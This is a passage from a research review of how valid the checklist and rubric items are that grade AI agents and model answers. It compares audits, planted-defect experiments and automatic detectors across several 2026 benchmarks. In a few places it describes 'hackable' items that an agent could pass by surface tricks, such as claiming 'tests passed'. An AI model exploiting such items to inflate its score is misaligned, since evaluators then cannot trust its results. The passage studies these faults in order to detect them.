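The most reliable items came from system prompts and memory files (stored notes on preferences and progress). The requirements in these sources are explicit, so an annotator can check an item against the text. For example, the generator adds little of its own when it turns a system prompt's ban on emoji into a checklist item.

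A skill document is harder to turn into items. It may describe a workflow with optional steps, and the generator has to decide which steps are compulsory, whether their order matters and how many items to write. Tool definitions raise similar problems because they describe the permitted arguments but often leave the correct sequence of calls implicit. Ding and colleagues found that items from these two sources were more likely to require too much or too little, or to conflate requirements.

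The pipeline may have made the skill items worse by requiring them even if no reference run supports them. For most sources, it creates items only if the source appears in a reference trajectory. But for tasks built around a skill, it ensures that the checklist covers the skill by always requiring items on whether the agent invoked the skill, chose the right one and followed the workflow.

In OctoBench, the agents did well on memory items and much worse on skill items, and one of Ding and colleagues' main conclusions is that skills are a persistent bottleneck. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every skill item on 58.45% of the relevant tasks, and MiniMax-M2.1 on only 12.33%. But skill items are also among the most fault-prone in the benchmark, and memory items among the least, so some of the apparent weakness could come from faults in the checklists.

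Faulty items that fail all agents equally would not explain the 46-point gap between those two models, but items that encode one agent's way of using a skill might explain part of it. Data on how often skill items are faulty, with examples of compliant runs that fail them, would help settle whether they do.

### An audit of whole rubrics

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited the rubrics in *Claw-Eval* one task at a time. Their benchmark has 300 tasks in which agents operate services such as email and calendars, work with images and video, or advise a simulated user. The human-curated rubrics contain 2,159 items, an average of 7.2 per task. A second author reviewed each rubric, and the researchers piloted the tasks on several models, then revised or removed the tasks that failed.

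The audit covered 180 tasks, each with some items that require a model's judgement. Two doctoral students in computer science reviewed each task independently and then discussed their disagreements. They considered whether the rubric matched the ability the task was meant to test, whether it covered the main conditions for success, and whether the grader had the evidence it needed.

| Task group | Tasks audited | Matched the intended ability | Covered the main conditions | Grader had the evidence |
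|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and workflows | 100 | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Images, video and documents | 50 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Conversations with a user | 30 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| All | 180 | 94.4% | 96.1% | 97.2% |

The percentages in the bottom row correspond to 10, 7 and 5 failing tasks. Ye and colleagues do not report how many tasks failed more than one test, so the number that passed all three could be anywhere from 158, if no failures overlapped, to 170, if they overlapped as much as possible. This means that between 88% and 94% of the rubrics were fully adequate. The remaining problems were mostly vague boundaries for partial credit and criteria whose scope needed to be more explicit.

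The high score for evidence is plausible given how the researchers wrote the open-ended items. In one task, the agent draws a floor plan from a video. The reference lists nine objects, the expected number of each, and ten directional relations between pairs of objects. The judge gives credit for an object only if it is present, correctly labelled and in the expected number.

Ye and colleagues also keep several records of each run, including logs from the services the agent used. In a separate study, they selected 27 cases in which their full grading system had found a safety violation or a failure to recover from an error, and a judge that saw only the conversation had not. Human reviewers, who did not know which system had flagged what, agreed with the full system on all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 error-recovery cases. Some violations were visible only in the service logs or in files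 the agent left behind. The same checklist item can therefore be checkable with one set of records and ungrounded with another.

The audit has two weaknesses as evidence about item quality. The paper gives no agreement figure for it, and the audit's questions concern the rubric as a whole, so an auditor could reasonably call a rubric adequate even if one of its seven items was poor.

### Faults in items that experts write

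*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) shows that experts make many of the same mistakes found in generated items. In one part of this Microsoft benchmark, models answer 120 professional questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Domain experts wrote the 5,414 yes-or-no statements used to score the answers.

A language model flagged possible faults in each rubric, and an expert then decided whether to keep, modify, split, merge or delete each flagged statement. An independent reviewer reran the model on the revised rubric and dealt with any remaining flags. Most rubrics needed two or three rounds of review. The researchers conclude that experts write good answers but need several attempts to break those answers into clear, separate statements.

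| Fault | Original item or items | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Two items name the same cybersecurity control as the justification | Keep one |
| Conflated | Injecting CO₂ is less associated with carbon removal, for two reasons | One item for each reason |
| Needlessly separate | One item limits untrusted devices to view access, and another limits unmanaged devices | One item for "untrusted or unmanaged" devices |
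| Ambiguous | "States downloads should be blocked" | Specify sensitive documents and non-compliant devices |
| Too broad | The board's structure can limit the CEO's power | Describe this board and how it can do so |
| About presentation | The recommendations appear as a list | Delete |
| Repeats the question | The board has three members | Delete |
| Demands one example | Raise self-sufficiency among participants from 18% to 35% | Accept any concrete, measurable goal |

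The last example resembles the over-specified items that a generator takes from a reference run, because it treats an expert's one good illustration as the only acceptable one. The ambiguous item, "Downloads should be blocked", probably made sense within the full reference answer, where the surrounding sentences supplied the conditions, but the separate statement omits them.

Some repairs create new problems. One merged separate items on untrusted and unmanaged devices into a single item that joins them with "or". A response that restricts untrusted devices but never mentions unmanaged ones would have passed one original item and failed the other. It could now pass the merged item in full, because the judge's instructions allow partial fulfilment when an item joins its conditions with "or". Using "and" instead would be stricter, but it would conflate two requirements. Keeping the items separate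 may have been better.

A judge's instructions can also hide a fault in a checklist item. In one worked example from Shaik and colleagues' judge prompt, an item requires a figure "in the Conclusion". The response gives the correct figure but has no section with that name, and the item is still marked as met. This verdict is sensible, but it depends on ignoring part of the item, and another judge might follow the wording and fail the response.

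The benchmark provides good examples of faults but no estimate of how common they are, because the researchers do not report how many items they changed. Their experts also examined only the items that the model had flagged, so a rubric with no remaining flags could still contain faults that the model does not detect.

### Generated and human-written rubrics compared

In *RIFT*, Qi and colleagues counted how many rubrics had each type of failure. The 85 rubrics came from five datasets, two with criteria written by people and three with generated criteria. Three experts coded each rubric, for a total of 255 annotations. The table shows the share of rubrics with each failure and the experts' average agreement on that label, measured by Cohen's kappa. "Low signal" means that responses of very different quality would get nearly the same score.

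| Failure | Generated rubrics | Human-written rubrics | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 86.7% | 52.6% | 0.59 |
| Non-atomic | 60.0% | 26.3% | 0.54 |
| Ungrounded | 46.7% | 42.1% | 0.73 |
| Low signal | 40.0% | 21.1% | 0.86 |
| Missing criteria | 36.7% | 47.4% | 0.69 |
| Redundant | 23.3% | 26.3% | 0.70 |
| Misaligned or rigid | 20.0% | 63.2% | 0.57 |
| Hackable | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.74 |

Generated rubrics were more often vague or bundled, while human-written ones more often graded the wrong thing or demanded too much. Adding up each column gives fairly close averages, 3.3 kinds of failure per generated rubric and 2.8 per human-written one, so the two differ mainly in which kinds of failure they have. Qi and colleagues recommend using models for broad coverage and experts to sharpen the criteria and correct misalignments.

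That recommendation is reasonable, but the comparison behind it is small. The paper does not give the size of the two groups. The percentages exactly match 30 generated and 19 human-written rubrics, which would mean that the table leaves out 36 of the 85. If those are the group sizes, the 95% Wilson intervals for "misaligned or rigid" are 10% to 37% for generated rubrics and 41% to 81% for human-written ones. The intervals for "subjective" and "non-atomic" overlap, so the differences in those two categories are less certain.

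The human-written and generated rubrics differ in more than authorship. The human-written rubrics came from datasets on research reports and complex instructions. The rubrics in one generated dataset came from pairs of responses that people had compared, and another dataset was meant to produce criteria for reward models. A fairer test would have people and models write rubrics for the same prompts.

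The experts also agreed least on the three labels with the largest differences between the groups. Their kappas were 0.54 for "non-atomic", 0.57 for "misaligned or rigid" and 0.59 for "subjective", compared with 0.86 for "low signal". Qi and colleagues attribute the disagreement over "misaligned or rigid" to different thresholds for strictness. One expert may accept a demand that another considers arbitrary, as with the spreadsheet formulas discussed earlier.

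The reported mean kappa is 0.64, although the eight values in the table average 0.68. Either figure indicates moderate to good agreement, but it probably rests on very few rubrics. With three annotators, a rubric on which one person dissents has one agreeing pair out of three. Every published pairwise agreement rate is 80.0%, 86.7% or 93.3%, which are the rates ten rubrics would give if one annotator dissented on three, two or one of them. All eight published values of Krippendorff's alpha also fit ten rubrics. If the final agreement check did use only ten, one more such dissent would lower a label's pairwise rate by 6.7 percentage points.

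### Do the faults matter for verdicts?

Qi and colleagues also tested whether rubrics with more failures led judges to disagree with people. They used two of the generated datasets that included human preferences between two responses. Rubrics averaged 3.66 failure labels when the judge's preference differed from the human one and 3.15 when the two matched. The correlation was 0.162 (p = 0.0021).

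The correlation of 0.162 is in the expected direction but weak. The number of failures accounts for less than 3% of the variation in whether the judge and the human agreed. A raw count also gives every failure equal weight, even though a redundant criterion may never change a preference and a misaligned one could reverse it.

The p-value may also be too low. At this correlation, a p-value of 0.0021 requires about 360 observations, over four times the number of rubrics the experts coded. If several comparisons shared a rubric, they were not independent. Prompts with no clear standard of quality might also produce both vague rubrics and disagreements between judges and people. In that case, repairing the rubrics would help less than the correlation suggests.

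### Comparisons with independently written criteria

Another way to assess a generated checklist is to compare it with one that people wrote separately for the same task. *DoGBench* does this for software documentation. Maintainers, who run open source projects, commented on anonymous drafts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned their comments into criteria. The maintainers then edited the list and approved each criterion. They did not see the generated rubrics, and the agents that wrote those rubrics had no access to the maintainers' criteria.

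The maintainers approved 242 criteria across 23 tasks. The generated rubrics covered 220 of them, missed 17 and conflicted with 5. Coverage was good, but the five conflicts (2.1%) may be worse than the omissions, because an agent could lose credit for doing what the maintainer wanted.

The match was much weaker in the other direction, with only 59.8% of 361 generated criteria having a counterpart in the maintainers' rubrics. The rest can still be valid. Of the 137 criteria absent from the maintainers' lists, 76 were routine or defensive checks, such as following the project's writing conventions or not inventing facts. Reviewers often leave such requirements unstated, and experts who later read the generated rubrics often agreed with the additions.

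The extra criteria still affect the score because the benchmark weights every criterion equally in the average, even though maintainers may consider many of the additions less important. The benchmark limits this effect by capping the score at 60 for any response that fails a critical criterion.

The maintainers' criteria are not a perfect standard either. Only one maintainer reviewed each task, and maintainers' priorities varied. For example, one wanted self-contained pages, while another preferred to reveal detail gradually. Each rubric took 30 minutes to an hour to write, so recruiting several maintainers per project was impractical. A model also drafted the maintainers' criteria from their comments, so these criteria may resemble the generated ones more than they would if people had written them from scratch.

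### What counts as a match

Comparing generated rubrics with expert ones requires a rule for deciding when two criteria match. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, made this comparison on 105 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of expert criteria that the generated rubric matched and the share of generated criteria that matched an expert one. F1 was about 0.5 when a model rated how similar the criteria were, but as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically entail the other.

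The rubrics were the same in both results, so a comparison that reports only "50% overlap" reveals little about validity unless it also defines overlap.

In finance, generated criteria can cover the same topics as expert criteria without matching their content. The rubrics generated in *FinAutoRubric* (2026) matched 60.8%, 40.7% and 80.8% of the expert criteria on three benchmarks. A match had to include the value the expert expected. Other generators named most of the expert criteria but left out the values. One of them, Qworld, covered more topics than FinAutoRubric on every benchmark, but its scores agreed least with the experts' scores.

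An item that checks whether a report "states the company's operating margin" would probably count as a match by topic, but without the correct figure it passes a report that gets the margin wrong. In the terms used here, the item's demand is grounded but a verdict on correctness is not. Expert criteria can also cause mismatches. In the benchmark with the 40.7% match rate, the expert rubrics include many facts the question never requested, so a generator that sticks to the question would miss them.

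According to Skalnes and colleagues, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared criteria for reproducing experiments by their wording and by embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. These comparisons are quick to run and repeatable, but they can miss the differences that matter most for validity. For example, "Runs the tests before the final edit" and "Runs the tests after the final edit" differ by one word, but an agent could pass one and fail the other.

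Skalnes and colleagues propose a behavioural test in which a model edits a response just enough to make it pass or fail one criterion, and a judge checks which other criteria have a different result. They applied it to responses from GPT-5.6 Terra and rubrics from three generators. Edits that made a response fail a generated criterion changed no expert criterion's result in 47% to 57% of cases. For edits that made a response pass a generated criterion, the figure was 82% to 87%.

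Most of the generated criteria that the responses failed therefore required things that earned no credit under the expert rubric. As with the documentation rubrics, some of these could be valid requirements that the experts omitted. The method shows that two rubrics differ in practice, but a person still has to decide which one is right.

### Overlapping items

The same editing method can detect overlap within one rubric. Skalnes and colleagues found the most overlap in the expert rubrics. When a response passed an expert criterion, editing the response to fail that criterion also made it fail at least one other in 53% of cases. When a response failed a criterion, editing it to pass that criterion also helped it pass another in 29% of cases.

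These figures are far higher than the occasional near-duplicates in OctoBench, but they also include distinct criteria that change together. If an edit removes a paragraph about medication, the response may fail one criterion on the dose and another on side effects, even though these are separate requirements. The method also depends on the model making small edits. Two criteria that change together are candidates for review, and the subset test described earlier can help decide whether they are duplicates.

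Reviewers of the documentation rubrics in *DoGBench* found overlapping criteria and tried to merge them, but merging sometimes lost important distinctions, so *DoGBench* kept the overlap. In another case, *DoGBench* revised three criteria about a new data type so that one covered its definition, one the rejection of invalid text and one the conversion to bytes. Separate criteria show when an agent gets the definition right but the other two wrong.

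Another criterion in the same rubric shows how hard it is to decide how much one item should cover. It requires the documentation to show the updated form of three functions. One agent updated two of them and failed. A reviewer could defend keeping the criterion whole because it covers one kind of change, but the agent gets no credit for its two correct updates. The criterion is also critical, so failing it caps the agent's score at 60.

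### Why item rates and rubric rates differ

Under 5% of OctoBench's items were faulty, but 86.7% of *RIFT*'s generated rubrics were subjective. These figures differ partly because one counts items and the other counts rubrics. A single vague item can lead an expert to label a whole rubric subjective, so longer rubrics have more chances to receive that label.

If each of n items has the same independent probability f of a given fault, the share of rubrics with at least one such fault is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Solving for f shows what fault rate per item would produce the rates that Qi and colleagues found in generated rubrics:

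| Failure | Share of generated rubrics | Rate per item, 5 items | Rate per item, 10 items | Rate per item, 32.7 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 86.7% | 33% | 18% | 6.0% |
| Non-atomic | 60.0% | 17% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| Ungrounded | 46.7% | 12% | 6.1% | 1.9% |

If checklists were as long as OctoBench's, 86.7% of rubrics would contain at least one subjective item when only 6% of items were subjective. With five items per rubric, 33% of items would have to be subjective to reach the same share of rubrics. If faults cluster in certain rubrics, the rates per item would be higher than the table shows, because each affected rubric would contain more faulty items.

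The difference in units explains only part of the gap. Even at 32.7 items, the three rates in the last column add up to nearly 11% if the faults fall on different items, which is more than double OctoBench's upper limit. Some of *RIFT*'s labels, such as "missing criteria" and "low signal", also describe a whole rubric rather than a single item, and every item in such a rubric could be valid.

Similar percentages are also hard to compare when one is for rubrics and the other is for individual items. Ye and colleagues found that 94.4% of Claw-Eval's rubrics matched the intended ability, close to OctoBench's 95% of items. But if 5% of items were faulty, about 31% of rubrics with 7.2 items would contain at least one faulty item. Either Claw-Eval's items were much better, or its auditors accepted a weak item in an otherwise adequate rubric, and the published results do not show which.

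Reviewers also applied different thresholds. *RIFT*'s experts looked for ways that rubrics fail, while OctoBench's annotators checked whether finished items met the benchmark's criteria. A borderline item could easily pass one review and fail the other.

The source material also differed. Ding and colleagues deliberately chose rules with a clear yes-or-no answer for OctoBench. The rubrics in *RIFT* include criteria for creative writing and general conversation, where the prompt may contain no precise rule for the generator to copy. OctoBench's 95% is therefore much stronger support for generating items from explicit instructions than for generating them to assess open-ended quality.

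The 95% figure applies to OctoBench's items after merging, deduplication and review, so anyone who uses a similar prompt without those steps should expect more faults. Ding and colleagues do not report how many items failed before the review, so the size of the increase is unknown. Shaik and colleagues could have measured the failures before review for expert-written items, because their loop recorded a model's flags on each draft, but counting those flags would miss any faults the model overlooked.

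## Planted defects and automatic detection

Human audits are expensive and can miss faults. Software could check every item in a benchmark, but researchers first have to find out which faults it can detect. One way is to take a good checklist, plant known defects in some of its items, and see whether the software detects them.

Aich and colleagues (2026) made 720 corrupted rubrics from 60 expert-written ones in a revised version of *RIFT*, the catalogue of rubric failures that Qi and colleagues introduced. The original rubrics were for tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

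### Breaking good items on purpose

The revised catalogue lists nine failures. One, miscalibrated weighting, changes only how many points each item is worth. Each of the other eight has an operator, a fixed procedure that introduces the failure into selected items. The examples in the table are invented and use the online shop's task.

| Planted defect | What the operator does | What an item might become |
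|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Replaces quantities and conditions with judgement words | "The new functions are well documented" |
| Ungrounded | Keeps the demand for a correct answer but removes the reference values or procedure | "The order totals are correct", without the expected totals |
| Non-atomic | Merges two items into one pass-or-fail statement | "Every new public function has type annotations as well as a docstring" |
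| Missing | Deletes the item | No item |
| Rigid | Adds an exact wording, format or method | "Every docstring is one sentence of at most ten words" |
| Redundant | Adds a paraphrase that the same runs pass and fail | A second item: "No new public function lacks a docstring" |
| Misaligned | Replaces the requirement with one that nobody requested | "The project's introduction lists every new function" |
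| Hackable | Replaces the requirement with a surface feature that is easy to inflate | "The final message contains the words 'tests passed'" |

Software makes the deletions, and a language model writes the other changes. The model receives the task and the whole rubric but may change only randomly selected items. A merged item takes the combined weight of the two items it replaces, and each corrupted rubric keeps the total weight of the original.

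The researchers used each operator to corrupt about half the items in each of the 60 rubrics, producing 480 versions. For 15 of the tasks, they also made versions with about a quarter and about three-quarters of the items corrupted, adding another 240.

### What the signals pick up

Aich and colleagues measured 17 signals on each rubric. The most informative was the content validity ratio (CVR), a measure from educational and psychological testing. A panel of N experts decides whether an item is essential, and if n of them agree that it is, the usual formula is:

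CVR = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

With five experts, an item has a CVR of 0.6 if four consider it essential and −0.6 if only one does.

The experts in this study are simulated. For each task, a model reads the instructions and writes one-line profiles of five experts, and GPT-5.5 rates the rubric's items in the role of each expert. For a task that involves reviewing how ambulance crews handled heart attacks, the experts include a medical director, a cardiologist and a documentation auditor.

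Other signals measure the items' relevance, the share that concern the core of the task, the number of items, the number that raters consider good or bad, and how much the items overlap. The table shows the largest change for six of the defects when half the items were corrupted. Cohen's d expresses the average change in standard deviations, and values above 0.8 usually count as large.

| Planted defect | Signal that changed most | Cohen's d |
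|---|---|---|
| Hackable | Average CVR | −2.83 |
| Rigid | Average CVR | −2.04 |
| Misaligned | Average CVR | −1.85 |
| Non-atomic | Number of items | −2.47 |
| Missing | Number of items | −2.30 |
| Redundant | Number of items | +2.30 |

The changes in CVR are plausible, since few experts would call it essential that a message contain the words "tests passed". To check that the changes did not depend on GPT-5.5, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score the clean rubrics and these three kinds of corrupted rubric. The effects were similar, between −1.89 and −2.51.

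The number of items changed simply because items were added, merged or deleted. Deleting half the items removed 7.3 per rubric on average, and the remaining items still looked sound individually. Redundancy also raised the overlap score, which no other defect did. But the score was no higher when three-quarters of the items had duplicates than when a quarter did, so it can suggest that duplicates exist without showing how many.

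Subjective and ungrounded items barely changed the signals. Both operators keep the item on its original topic, so a panel still considers it relevant. For ungrounded items, the largest change in any signal was 0.32 standard deviations.

### Naming the planted defect

A classifier that used the signals named the planted defect correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a frontier model asked directly. The frontier model recognized only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound and missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification. The classifier found 78% of those cases from a pattern across several signals, in which relevance fell slightly while CVR stayed steady.

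The frontier model did considerably better on the other seven defects. Its overall accuracy of 56.7% implies that it named 65% to 70% of them correctly, depending on whether that figure includes the sound rubrics. Its main weaknesses were therefore ungrounded items and false alarms. If 70 out of 100 new checklists were sound, a model with the same false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 57 of those 70, and a pipeline that acted on its answers would rewrite many good items.

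Someone checking a new checklist could not expect the classifier's 75% either, because the classifier compares the checklist with its clean original. The loss of seven items is obvious next to the full rubric, but a new checklist has no full version, and checklists vary in length.

CVR depends less on the original. When a hackable rubric and a clean one were chosen at random, the hackable one had the lower average CVR in about 87% of pairs. The figure was 85% for rigid rubrics and 82% for misaligned ones. A low average CVR is therefore a reasonable warning sign even for a new checklist.

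The planted defects were also unusually dense. If 5% of items were faulty, which is consistent with OctoBench's audit, a typical checklist would contain one or two faults. In the experiment, the average CVR of hackable rubrics fell in proportion to the share of corrupted items, by 1.55 for a share of 100%. If that relationship holds at low shares, corrupting 5% of the items would lower the average by about 0.08, compared with about 0.8 at the share in the table. A detector would do better to examine each item's CVR than the checklist's average.

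Each corrupted rubric also had only one kind of defect, whereas the human-coded rubrics in the first *RIFT* study averaged about three. Defects can hide one another, as when merging some items and duplicating others leaves the number of items unchanged.

The five simulated experts are one model with five different profile lines, so they may share the same blind spots. Their agreement that an item is essential is weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

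### Why merged items look more relevant

Merging items raised the rubrics' weighted average relevance by 1.5 standard deviations, though it should have made them look worse. This can happen if raters judge a merged item by its most important part. Suppose a checklist has four items of equal weight, two with a relevance of 1.0 and two with a relevance of 0.4, so the average is 0.7. If each high-relevance item is joined to a low-relevance one with "and", both merged items get a relevance of 1.0, and the average rises to 1.0.

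The more items the researchers merged, the higher the weighted average rose, even though the requirements stayed the same. A generator rewarded for average relevance could therefore learn to write conflated items, because bundling a weak requirement with a strong one is easier than finding a better requirement.

Aich and colleagues conclude that merging items can improve any quality measure based on their average relevance. Their results support this most clearly for the weighted average, in which a merged item has the weight of both its sources. The plain average did not change significantly. A developer who uses relevance as a target could avoid the problem by splitting each item into its separate requirements before rating them, or by penalizing conflated items.

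### Detecting faults that nobody planted

Planted defects have a known answer, but they may not resemble the faults that generators produce. In the first version of *RIFT*, Qi and colleagues tested four detectors on 50 human-labelled rubrics whose faults had arisen naturally. One detector was GPT-5.2, which received the catalogue's definitions and examples and listed the failures it found. The other three were statistical signals. Two measured how far different models agreed when applying the rubric, and the third measured how much the rubric's scores varied across four responses to the same prompt.

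The researchers report F1, which balances missed faults against false alarms. An F1 score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a detector that flags every rubric can score well when a fault is common. Such a detector misses no faults, and the fraction of its flags that are correct is p, the fraction of rubrics with the fault, so its F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p).

The last column gives an estimate of this baseline, based on the assumption that each fault was as common in the test rubrics as in the researchers' comparison of generated and human-written rubrics.

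| Failure | GPT-5.2 with the catalogue | Best statistical signal | Flagging every rubric (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Misaligned or rigid | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Missing criteria | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Low signal | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Non-atomic | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Redundant | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Ungrounded | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Hackable | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

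The highest score in the table, 0.86 for subjective wording, is among the least impressive because almost three-quarters of the rubrics in the comparison were subjective, so flagging all of them would score about the same. GPT-5.2 was most useful for detecting redundant criteria and misaligned or rigid ones, where it clearly beat the baseline.

It did worse than the baseline on ungrounded criteria, which fits the frontier model's failure in the planted experiment. Detecting this fault requires noticing that the rubric lacks necessary reference values, and "the totals are correct" looks like a good criterion even without them. Variation in the scores was a better signal for this fault, with an F1 of 0.72.

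Even these modest results are somewhat optimistic. For each statistical signal, the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on the same 50 rubrics, so an uninformative signal would still match the baseline. Hackable rubrics were also rare, so the scores in that row depend on very few cases.

A detector may do better if it can compare an evaluation with the other parts of the task. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, gave models the instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software environment for each task, and had them look for contradictions. In one task, the instructions requested molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the script searched for drug names. Several rounds of human review had missed this mismatch.

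In a set of 50 bioinformatics tasks, experts had independently made revisions covering 24 separate issues. Five models together found 20 of them (83.3%) for less than $15. On another benchmark, the original authors confirmed 12 defects that the method had found.

This is good evidence that models can find real faults, but it does not give a false-alarm rate. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that an extra finding may be a real defect the experts missed, so they measure only how often findings match known issues. The method also checks scoring scripts and reference programs, which offer firmer evidence of a contradiction than a checklist item alone. A version for checklists could compare each item with the agent's instructions and the judge's records, as a human annotator does in the grounding test.

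### The screening stage in *APTER*

Some generation pipelines already include automatic checks. *APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training models in mathematics and medicine with generated rubrics. One model drafts the items, and another merges the drafts. An "Auditor" then marks each item to be kept, modified or deleted, and a "Refiner" makes the changes.

The Auditor looks for overlap between items and for four faults within them:

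- The item bundles several points.
- It is generic and does not follow from the specific question.
- It rewards surface features such as length.
- Its wording leaves the boundary between pass and fail unclear.

Of the rubrics for 5,000 mathematics questions, the Refiner left only 7.0% unchanged. It deleted at least one item in 61.4% of the rubrics and modified at least one in 82.4%. The average rubric shrank from 4.82 items to 4.09. Overlap was the most commonly reported problem, with 5,424 cases, compared with 1,439 of surface bias and 456 of unclear boundaries.

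These figures count the model's actions, so they would be high if either the drafts were poor or the Auditor was too strict. The frontier model in the revised *RIFT* study found fault with most sound rubrics, so an overly strict Auditor is a serious possibility. Having people check a sample of kept, modified and deleted items would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Wang, Li and colleagues instead tested the stage by training models. A model trained with the refined rubrics scored 2.4 to 5.0 points higher on four benchmarks than one trained with the drafts. This suggests that the changes helped overall, although each condition had only one training run. The comparison does not show which changes helped or whether the remaining items were valid.

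One rubric from the training records suggests that some items penalize valid methods. The question is how many squares have at least two corners among those of a regular 12-sided polygon, and the answer is 183. One item requires the solver to generate squares from pairs of points and then remove duplicates, "avoiding inefficient enumeration by side length or tilt angle". The question did not prescribe a method, so a solver who counted by side length and reached 183 would fail an item worth 9 of the rubric's 27 points.

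That item is over-specified, a fault missing from the Auditor's list. The model that merges the drafts has an instruction not to treat one solution path as the only correct one, but the item still got through. Experts also review samples of rubrics and responses in this pipeline. In one illustrative case, an expert removed a requirement for at least three calculation steps, which is the same kind of fault.

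### Screening by comparing models

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko and colleagues screen items using model responses as well as the items' wording. They collect five responses from a stronger model and three from a weaker one, and a judge applies each item three times to each response. The "strong–weak edge" is the stronger model's pass rate minus the weaker model's.

The pipeline deletes an item if its edge is below −0.10, because an item that the weaker model passes more often may reward the wrong thing. It also deletes items that another model flags as satisfiable by an evasive or weak response.

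With so few responses, the edge is a noisy measure. Suppose both models meet a valid requirement in 80% of their responses and the judge makes no mistakes. The true edge is zero, but the measured edge will fall below −0.10 by chance about 37% of the time.

The test can also favour the wrong items, because the edge measures whether an item separates the two models, not whether it is valid. If the stronger model usually uses Python's `csv` module and the weaker one does not, an item that requires the module has a high edge and stays. If the weaker model often stops before editing anything, it will pass "leaves the JSON export unchanged" more often than the stronger model, and the pipeline may delete an item that the user explicitly asked for.

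To test the pipeline, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked responses from eight models with the generated rubrics and with expert-written ones. The rank correlation between the two rankings, averaged across four benchmarks, was 0.364 for the initial rubrics, 0.395 after the pipeline added items and 0.408 after it deleted some. A second round of additions and deletions raised it to 0.428. On consumer tasks, however, the first round of deletions lowered the correlation from 0.376 to 0.354, a change well within the margin of error.

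Rank correlation does not detect some faults. For example, an unnecessary item that all eight models fail lowers every score but leaves the order unchanged. The expert rubrics are also imperfect. The researchers excluded one benchmark's chemistry tasks because their rubrics had vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision. The researchers did not have people judge whether individual generated items were valid, and they recommend that experts always review the rubrics.

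They tried two other steps that failed, and left both out of the pipeline. The first used several model calls to remove duplicate items. Deleting every item that any call flagged removed distinct requirements, while deleting only those that all the calls flagged left duplicates behind. The second had a model compare responses with an expert's answer and turn the differences into new items, but these items treated the expert's particular choices as requirements.

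### What passes the checks can still be invalid

The clearest comparison between automatic screening and human judgement comes from a study of generated edits to research papers rather than checklists. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) needed edits that changed only the presentation, as well as "evidence removals", which delete one experimental result and leave the rest of the paper coherent. A model proposed the edits, and two automatic checks screened them.

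First, a program checked that numbers, equations, citations and headings were still present. Then GPT-6.1-Sol compared the edit with the original and judged whether the meaning had changed. For a removal, it instead judged whether exactly one result had been removed and the paper was still coherent. The researchers also combined accepted rewrites into new versions of whole papers, and GPT-6.1-Sol checked each version as a whole.

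After the experiment, one of the researchers audited 99 of the admitted texts without seeing the checkers' verdicts or the papers' scores.

| Type of edit | Proposals | Passed the automatic checks | Admitted texts audited | Judged invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph rewrites | 4,712 | 70.5% | 20 | 0 |
| Combined rewrites | 708 | 96.5% | 59 | 0 |
| Evidence removals | 198 | 51.5% | 20 | 6 |

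The checks rejected almost half of the evidence removals, a far higher share than for any other type of edit, yet 30% of the audited removals that passed were invalid. All six invalid removals left a coherence problem, such as an empty heading or a count of experiments that no longer matched, even though the checker had instructions to look for such problems. Two also removed more than one result.

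The samples are small. The 95% interval for invalid removals runs from 11.9% to 54.3%, and finding no faults in 20 paragraph rewrites is compatible with a fault rate of up to 13.9%. The only auditor was also an author, and it is unknown whether another person would have agreed.

The breakdown by type is still useful because the pooled rate of 6% would hide the problem with removals. A checklist filter could likewise work well for items about explicit rules and badly for items about workflows.

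Yang and Wang did not audit a sample of the rejected edits, so it is unknown how often the checks rejected sound ones. For a checklist, deleting valid items matters as much as letting faulty ones through, because each deleted item may have been the only one testing a requirement.

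## Whether agreement between judges shows that an item is clear

Another way to check an item automatically is to have several judges apply it to the same responses. If competent judges reach different verdicts, they may have understood the item differently, so disagreement could reveal ambiguity. This test needs no human labels, and a benchmark with several judges, such as OctoBench, already has the data.

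However, judges can also disagree because one of them overlooked a tool call, or agree because they all made the same mistake. The value of the test depends on how often such errors happen.

### Do judges and people split on the same items?

*FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used judge agreement to select items for a benchmark of financial research reports. Ten systems each wrote a report on each of 104 queries, and language models wrote 14,450 yes-or-no items based on those reports. Three judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) then applied each item to all ten reports for its query. An item passed only if the judges were unanimous on every report, and 25.5% of items did.

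To test this approach, three experienced financial analysts judged a sample of 4,052 cases, each consisting of one item and one report.

| | Analysts unanimous | Analysts split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges unanimous | 2,867 | 569 | 3,436 |
| Judges split | 245 | 371 | 616 |

The analysts disagreed on 60% of the cases where the judges disagreed, but on only 17% of the others. Disagreement between judges is therefore a good reason to look at an item more closely. But the judges were unanimous on 569 (61%) of the 940 cases where the analysts disagreed, so a reviewer who checked only the cases where the judges disagreed would miss these.

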